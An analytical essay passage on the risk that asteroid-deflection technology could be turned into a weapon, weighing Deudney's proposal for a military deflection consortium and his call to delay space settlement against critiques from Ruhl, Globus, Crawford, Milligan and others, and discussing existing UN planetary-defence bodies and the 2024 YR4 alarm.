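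RAND and Globus differ on how often an attacker would have a suitable asteroid, mostly because they consider asteroids of different sizes. RAND expects one every few weeks or months, while Globus thinks an attacker might wait centuries for a large one that could hit a particular target. The Moon is 60 Earth radii away, so about 3,600 times as many asteroids pass within its distance as hit the Earth. Asteroids of 100 metres to a few hundred metres hit once in a few thousand years, so they should come that close about once a year. Kilometre-sized asteroids hit once every 500,000 years, so one should come that close about every 140 years. Sagan and Ostro's figure of one opportunity every few years includes asteroids that pass much farther away.

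Deterrence matters little to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, and Sagan and Ostro had worried about "the indiscriminate murder of multitudes". Ruhl considers groups like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and argues that anyone able to move a large asteroid could also build simpler weapons of mass destruction. A contagious biological weapon would be much cheaper. He admits that military bureaucracies sometimes pursue weapons with little military use, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

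Cheaper weapons affect the inequality because m includes only catastrophes that would not otherwise have happened. If a cult would have released a pathogen anyway, its ability to move an asteroid adds nothing to m. This is the best reason to think that m is small while everyone lives on Earth, but neither Ruhl nor RAND gives a figure to show whether it is smaller than one in several hundred thousand per century.

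### Attacks between settled worlds

Deudney expects that an asteroid attack on Earth will no longer be suicidal once people live on Mars and the asteroids, because dust that darkened Earth's sky would not harm a Martian colony. He expects the settled worlds to quarrel over resources and favourable positions, as states on Earth do, and notes that analysts are already gaming a conflict with China over icy craters on the Moon. He also expects colonists to diverge biologically from people on Earth, faster if they use genetic engineering, and eventually to become separate species, so that a war between worlds would also be a war between species.

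The Earth's stronger gravity would also put it at a disadvantage. Escaping from the Earth's surface requires a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second, against about 5 for Mars, so each kilogram launched from the Earth needs about five times as much energy. Leaving a small asteroid takes almost none. A Martian colony would also be closer to the main asteroid belt. *Dark Skies*, in a passage that Ruhl quotes, predicts that such a colony would probably gain military superiority over the Earth long before its population reached a sizeable fraction of the Earth's.

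The Earth's gravity also helps an attacker by pulling in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss. For an asteroid approaching at 16 kilometres per second, this effectively makes the Earth about 50% larger as a target. But the energy advantage is mostly over defenders who launch from the ground. A government on Earth that kept its defences in orbit or on the Moon would not have to lift them out of the Earth's gravity well each time. The colonies would be vulnerable too, and Globus argues that they would be so fragile that their inhabitants would have good reason to avoid provoking anyone.

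Deudney revises Sagan's view of when the human danger is greatest. Sagan thought it was near and would recede as politics on Earth matured, whereas Deudney thinks it is slight now and will grow as people spread into space. For Deudney, then, m in the inequality is low now and rises later, which is why he can support planetary defence while opposing the settlement of Mars.

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College in London, largely accepts this part of the argument in his review of *Dark Skies* for Science & Global Security. He writes that if nobody can curb anarchy between worlds, a deliberate strike with a large asteroid is "almost certainly" likelier than a civilisation-destroying natural impact within the next few centuries. At Ord's odds, with comets included, the natural risk over three centuries is only about 1 in 20,000, so Crawford would be right even if the chance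 of an attack were small. But he thinks a federal government could prevent the anarchy.

RAND's objection about cost is much weaker in this future, because miners and settlers would already have built the infrastructure, but the delay would remain. Ruhl calculates that even an object as fast as the fastest known asteroids, about 386,000 kilometres per hour, would need more than 24 days to travel the average distance from Mars to the Earth. The negotiations that the threat was meant to influence might be over by then. He also doubts that a civilisation able to redirect asteroids would use them as weapons when it could build directed-energy weapons, which strike at the speed of light and can be reused.

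Ruhl concedes that space settlement may make someone more likely to want to destroy a whole world. But he finds it equally plausible that Earth will stay politically divided, leaving a Martian government with friends there as well as enemies, and that an invader would rather take Earth's resources than ruin them. An asteroid large enough to affect the whole planet would be a poor weapon in either case.

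Globus objects more broadly that Deudney never compares the future he fears with one in which nobody leaves the Earth. Without settlements, a nuclear war, a pandemic or a large natural impact could end humanity. Once many settlements could support themselves, Globus argues, even a successful asteroid attack on the Earth would leave survivors who might repopulate it. Crawford worries that waiting several centuries could mean missing a narrow chance to gain a foothold in the Solar System.

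This is a serious gap in Deudney's argument. The inequality treats all catastrophes as equally bad, but one that kills everybody is worse than one that leaves people alive on other worlds, so settlement could raise the chance of an attack and still lower the chance of extinction. How much it would lower the chance of extinction depends on how self-sufficient the settlements became. Kenneth Roy, an engineer who reviewed *Dark Skies* for the website Centauri Dreams, expects them to need regular imports of plants, animals and microbes from Earth. Globus complains that Deudney quantifies nothing, but Globus's own comparison gives only rough dates for the threats, with no probabilities.

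Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, questions whether space deserves special alarm. He sides with the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, who sees asteroid weapons as a new version of the old problem of dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and destructive ends. Milligan accepts that expansion brings strategic risks but sees no obvious alternative with smaller ones. This is a fair warning against treating disaster as the natural end of expansion, but it does not answer Deudney's point about the biosphere. No earlier dual-use technology let one group ruin the only planet another group lived on while staying safe on a different one.

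### Accidents and disguised attacks

None of the arguments about military usefulness apply to accidents, because accidents need no motive. Sagan and Ostro mention incompetent or careless technicians, and proposals to put asteroids into orbit around the Earth for mining. Founders Pledge posted a version of Ruhl's analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one reader of it suggests that many small changes to asteroid orbits might add up and make the Solar System less predictable.

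Random changes to asteroids' orbits should turn about as many away from the Earth as towards it, so the main problem would be that astronomers had to keep redoing their surveys. Bringing asteroids close to the Earth on purpose is more dangerous, because a small mistake could then cause an impact. How bad the disaster could be depends on which asteroids miners choose to move, and limiting the size of those asteroids would rule out the worst cases.

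Ruhl also imagines sabotage, in which a cult hacks into a deflection mission and disables it, so that an asteroid already on course for Earth hits it. This would require no skill in targeting. But the asteroid would have hit without the mission anyway, so the sabotage lowers e, the chance that the defence works, and adds nothing to m. Hijacking a test on a harmless asteroid could add to m, although the hackers would then face the full difficulty of aiming the asteroid.

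Cole and Cox thought an attacker could pass off an asteroid strike as a natural disaster. This is now much less plausible for large asteroids, because astronomers know the orbits of nearly all of them and would have to explain any change. But a state that found a smaller asteroid before anyone else could keep it secret and move it unobserved. A fuller survey with public orbits would make this harder, though it would also give attackers more asteroids to choose from.

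The opposite mistake, taking a natural strike for an attack, has already happened. After the Chelyabinsk explosion in 2013, a Russian politician blamed an American weapons test, according to a briefing from the American Foreign Policy Council. In 2018 fireballs exploded over the Bering Sea, between Russia and the United States, and over Thule in Greenland, where the United States has radar to warn of a nuclear attack. Stevenson remarks that the Tunguska explosion might have set off a nuclear war if it had happened fifty years later. The inequality leaves out this danger, and such accusations would be easier to believe if someone could steer asteroids.

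## Who should be allowed to move asteroids

In his essay for Open Forum, Deudney proposes a law against any single state or corporation changing an asteroid's orbit. A deflection consortium of leading states would have the sole legal authority to map and divert asteroids, and the resources to do so. He compares letting private companies develop the technology to letting them develop the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

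The consortium is part of Deudney's larger programme. In the 2023 essay, he asks the leading spacefaring states to conduct all redirection tests together, to avoid a scramble for the asteroids' resources, and to strengthen the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that underlies most space law. He refers to the treaty's "common heritage of mankind" provisions, but that phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. In *Dark Skies*, he makes his largest demand, that humanity put off ambitious expansion into space, including colonies, for "at least several centuries". He hopes present decisions can "tilt things in the right direction", though he does not think they will settle the big choices of the distant future.

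### A consortium of rivals

An organisation with sole control of such a destructive technology could itself become dangerous. Deudney expects some people to fear that it would grow into a world government by stealth, and he relies on rivalry between its member states to prevent this. Members of those states' armed forces would run it, because a separate body of international civil servants might come to identify with the organisation and try to enlarge it. Military officers answer to their own governments, and those governments distrust one another and would presumably refuse to give the organisation more power.

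Deudney concedes that the consortium could break up, leaving several states able to use asteroids as weapons. He thinks members would have a strong incentive to keep it together as long as it stuck to its narrow mission and private companies stayed out. This is plausible, since a member that left would no longer see what its rivals were doing. But distrust also gives each member a reason to prepare for a breakup, and staffing the consortium with military personnel would give the expertise to the people best placed to use it for weapons. A consortium with its own staff and equipment might survive a quarrel better, but it would be closer to the world state that Deudney wants to avoid.

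As a safeguard, the members could divide the equipment so that none of them could run a mission alone. This would make a breakup of the group less dangerous, but it would also let one member stop a deflection by withholding its part. Deudney's two essays do not discuss this safeguard.

Sagan and Ostro had dismissed United Nations control as unrealistic. Deudney's consortium is smaller than the United Nations, so it is perhaps easier to create. But if it failed, the world would have to rely on a balance between armed rivals, which Sagan and Ostro had also dismissed.

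McKenna (*In Search of Global Security*, 2021) finds the plan hard to reconcile with the rest of Deudney's arms control programme, which restricts the invention and testing of new weapons. Deudney warns that asteroid redirection could become "the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised", so a consortium that developed it would violate those restrictions. McKenna adds that a promise not to act without the other members cannot guarantee that none will defect, or that nobody will use the technology in a crisis.

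The objection about defection is weaker than it looks. No arms control agreement is guaranteed to hold, and without a consortium each state could develop the technology alone without breaking any promise. The inconsistency is harder to answer, but a consortium could partly address it by limiting itself to pushes of a few centimetres per second, which are enough to deflect an asteroid found early but far too weak to aim most asteroids at the Earth. In his analysis for Founders Pledge, Ruhl mentions a similar option, a ban on highly manoeuvrable deflection systems. Such limits would weaken the defence against large asteroids and comets found late.

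McKenna would prefer a United Nations space agency with a "Space Guard", a peacekeeping force of civilians and soldiers that would protect satellites and joint projects. He draws on a 1962 plan in which such an agency would own rockets and license everyone else's. This would require states to give up more power than Deudney asks them to, and they could still defect.

### The bodies that already exist

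In December 2013, ten months after the Chelyabinsk explosion, the United Nations General Assembly welcomed recommendations to set up two bodies for planetary defence. The International Asteroid Warning Network finds and tracks threatening objects, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works out what could be done about them. Neither is much like Deudney's consortium.

| | Warning network | Advisory group | Deudney's consortium |
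|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Observatories, space agencies, skilled amateurs | Mostly national space agencies | Leading states |
| Staff | Mostly civilian | Mostly civilian | Military |
| Task | Find, track and warn | Plan and recommend | Map and move |
| Authority | Members agree to share findings | Advice only | Sole legal right to act |

Johnson (2025), in *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense*, reports that the warning network had more than 40 signatories in 2023. The network receives no money from the United Nations. Byers and Boley count 18 space agencies in the advisory group, including those of the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Johnson's count of 26 members also includes observers and the warning network. The group meets twice a year for a few days. Its members can launch a mission without its permission, and national governments would decide whether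 to follow its advice.

The warning network shows why Deudney should drop his proposal for a monopoly on mapping. Anyone with a suitable telescope may join if they agree to communicate openly, and astronomers send almost all their observations to a public clearing house so that others can check the orbits. A military body with sole authority over mapping would have fewer telescopes, and outsiders would be unable to notice if one of its members had secretly moved an asteroid.

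Byers and Boley also object to military control. They argue that armed forces tend to prefer forceful methods, have no part in the present planning, and cooperate with fewer countries than space agencies do. They want states to commit in advance, preferably by treaty, to keeping space agencies in charge. They point out that civilian agencies run the International Space Station, where Americans and Russians work together. Deudney also cites the station as evidence that rivals can cooperate in space, but because civilians run it, it supports a civilian consortium better than a military one. He argues that using soldiers would keep the organisation from growing, but civilian staff on loan from their governments could do that just as well.

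### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and at first gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. On the Torino scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10, a chance of 1 per cent or more of a damaging impact within ten years merits the attention of public officials. The warning network and the advisory group responded, and Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin write in *Enabling planetary defense* (June 2026) that the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". The threat soon disappeared as astronomers learned more about the orbit.

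If astronomers had confirmed an impact instead, someone would have had to decide whether to push the asteroid, and in which direction. The possible impact points lay along a strip of the Earth's surface called the risk corridor, which at first included India. Suppose the asteroid had been heading for the centre of the Earth and a spacecraft had struck it in 2028. By the earlier deflection formula, changing its velocity by about 1.7 centimetres per second would have made it miss in 2032. Half that change would have moved it only about 3,000 kilometres, and it would probably have hit a different country.

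A partial failure could therefore kill people who had been safe before the mission, and their government would have reason to object. The 1972 Liability Convention requires a state that launches a space object to pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Kendal and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether this covers an asteroid that a spacecraft has pushed. They worry that the risk of liability might discourage states from attempting a deflection. Byers and Boley consider whether a threatened country could claim self-defence if it attacked the launch site, though they think this is unlikely to arise.

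No treaty specifies who may authorise a deflection. The Outer Space Treaty reserves celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, which would presumably rule out steering one into an enemy, but it does not prohibit a state from deflecting an asteroid on its own. It requires a state to consult other states before any activity that might interfere harmfully with those states' work in space, but not to obtain their consent, so a government could hear every objection and still launch.

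Deudney's consortium would settle who may act, which is an advantage over the present arrangement, but he does not explain in his essays how its members would decide. If each had a veto, one could block a deflection that the others thought essential. Under majority rule, the consortium might move the danger towards a state in the risk corridor. Countries that are not leading states would have no vote. Kendal and colleagues, by contrast, want planetary defence groups to include countries that cannot launch anything, and want the regions most directly threatened to have a right to help.

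A 2019 exercise described by Byers and Boley shows that states can act together and still fail to agree on the most important decision. In the scenario, an asteroid was eight years from hitting the Denver area, about as much time as the world would have had with 2024 YR4. The American, European, Russian, Chinese and Japanese space agencies launched six spacecraft, and three reached the asteroid. One of the collisions broke it apart, and a 60-metre fragment continued towards New York. The participants had considered sending a nuclear device as a backup but could not agree on it in time.

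### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear explosives are the hardest case for any shared system. Kendal and colleagues report that experts widely regard them as the only method now available for asteroids wider than two kilometres or found at short notice. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids any nuclear explosion in outer space. It binds the United States, Russia, Britain and India, but not China or France. Byers and Boley argue that the ban has become customary law, which would bind them too. Kendal and colleagues think the treaty might allow an explosion far from the Earth, because its purpose was to protect the human environment from radioactivity.

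The Outer Space Treaty separately forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth or station them in space. On one reading, a state could still launch a nuclear device from the ground straight at an asteroid but could not keep one waiting in space. This reading would rule out the fastest defence against an asteroid found late.

The United Nations Security Council could override these bans by declaring the asteroid a threat to international peace. Like Deudney's consortium, the Council gives special power to a few leading states that distrust one another. Any of the five permanent members could veto the mission, and Byers and Boley think a veto could prevent rash action as well as block necessary action. If the Council did nothing, a state could use a nuclear device anyway and plead necessity, but it would have to show that it had no other way to prevent a grave and imminent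 danger and that it had not seriously harmed the essential interests of others.

Deudney also wants states to come close to eliminating nuclear weapons, but a consortium would have to keep some or accept that it could not stop the largest asteroids. Kendal and colleagues imagine an explosive that could detonate only for planetary defence. But the advisory group's legal experts, whom Byers and Boley quote, doubt that anyone could easily build a device with no use against other targets.

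### How current and proposed missions compare

The DART mission met few of Deudney's conditions. Its purpose was narrow and defensive, but NASA led it, with some European and Italian participation. The United States informed the advisory group but did not ask other states for consent.

China has announced plans for a deflection test. According to Kendal and colleagues, one of its defence-industry agencies reportedly advertised for experts to join a planetary defence team around the time of the alarm over 2024 YR4. A test under Chinese control would break Deudney's rule against action by a single government, as the DART mission did, even if China shared all its results. To follow the rule, China would have to run the test jointly with the United States and the other leading spacefaring states.

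Private missions would fail his test outright. The Outer Space Treaty already makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Byers and Boley imagine Elon Musk's SpaceX trying to deflect an asteroid because governments were moving too slowly. The United States would be answerable for any damage, so it would have good reason to regulate the company. But a company needs approval from only one government, a gap that Deudney's ban would close.

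The asteroid Apophis, about 340 metres wide, will pass some 38,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre on 13 April 2029. Many teams have proposed missions to it. A spacecraft that only observes Apophis would not break Deudney's rule against changing orbits, though it might infringe the consortium's monopoly on mapping. The danger is that a spacecraft might accidentally hit Apophis and push it towards a keyhole, a small region near the Earth where a passing asteroid enters an orbit that later hits the planet. Radar observations in 2021 showed that Apophis will miss the keyholes in 2029. Byers and Boley think Apophis is relatively safe to visit, but they warn that other asteroids will not be, and that publicity may tempt private groups to send their own missions.

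This suggests that Deudney's rule is too narrow, because it covers deliberate changes of orbit but not risky visits to asteroids. Byers and Boley would have the advisory group's experts review such missions in advance. Governments could agree to these reviews without creating a consortium.

Kendal and colleagues also ask whether planetary defenders should remove the near-Earth asteroids Apophis and Bennu as future threats before either is on course to hit Earth. If the consortium's narrow mission included this, the consortium could move asteroids regularly and would gain the practice needed to use one as a weapon. Deudney would do better to limit the consortium to moving asteroids with a substantial chance of impact and running a few small tests.

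### Whether to give up settlement

The consortium would do little to stop the attack that worries Deudney most, one launched from a settled world, because a Martian government might not join or obey it. His plan therefore depends mainly on nobody settling Mars or the asteroids. Without settlements, there would be no likely attackers and no industry to perfect their methods.

Milligan accepts the case for regulating asteroid redirection but rejects this second demand. He treats asteroid weapons as an ordinary dual-use problem, so he looks for ways to manage the technology, and he sees no realistic way to make everyone give up expansion. He compares giving up expansion to giving up nuclear weapons, which he wishes humanity had done but cannot imagine it doing soon. He argues that even a tenfold increase in the risk would not create the political means to do so.

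The comparison is too pessimistic about the near future. A state that gave up nuclear weapons in the 1950s could have found itself defenceless against a rival within a few years, but no state will soon lose a war because it has failed to settle Mars. Settlement also needs decades of enormous spending, which governments can decline to provide. Milligan's objection is much stronger over several centuries, because every country and company able to build a colony would have to hold back for the whole period.

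Milligan also worries that Deudney's limits would hold back science. Venus gave scientists an example of runaway global warming, and Milligan thinks studying other planets properly will require more infrastructure in space than Deudney would allow. Deudney supports joint science bases on the Moon, so the two disagree about scale. Milligan does not show that planetary science requires colonies or moving asteroids.

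Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, would let settlement go ahead under a federal government. He argues that humanity needs such a government on Earth anyway to deal with nuclear war and climate change, and that it could later extend to other worlds, as the United States grew from 13 states to 50. Each colony would belong to the federation from the start and run its own local affairs. In the nearer term, he suggests stronger United Nations oversight of space and a world space agency.

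Deudney considers interplanetary government in *Dark Skies* but thinks it impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford replies that distance is no obstacle, because a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, whereas in 1787 a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. But a federal government also has to enforce its laws, and it would need months to send anyone to Mars. Crawford acknowledges the American Civil War but argues that the union probably prevented many others. However, a single civil war between worlds that could direct asteroids at each other might destroy a planet.

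Crawford and Deudney disagree less than they appear to. Crawford writes that expansion can proceed safely "only within the framework of a pre-existing federal structure", so he too would have settlers wait for political institutions. He hopes those institutions will develop this century, while Deudney expects the wait to last several centuries. In a 2018 essay that Crawford quotes, Deudney also wrote that threats such as nuclear war almost certainly require "some version of substantial world government". According to Crawford, Deudney trusts such a government to stay free only if it has no rivals in space, because fear of an outside enemy pushes governments towards tyranny.

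Ruhl doubts that anyone should spend much on this danger now. Because future weapons are hard to predict, he advises donors to support arms control in general, for example by training specialists who could work on whatever weapon emerges. That is sensible for a charity with limited money, but it does not address whether governments should adopt a rule that costs little when they have the chance.

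Ruhl lists several such rules for readers who take the threat more seriously. Deudney's own rule is that only international consortia should deflect asteroids. Another would require states to share the exact path of any asteroid they planned to move, and a third would make mining companies keep the asteroids they moved a minimum distance from the Earth. States could adopt the last two without giving up settlement or creating a new military organisation. The mining rule would be easiest to agree on before any company has invested in moving asteroids.
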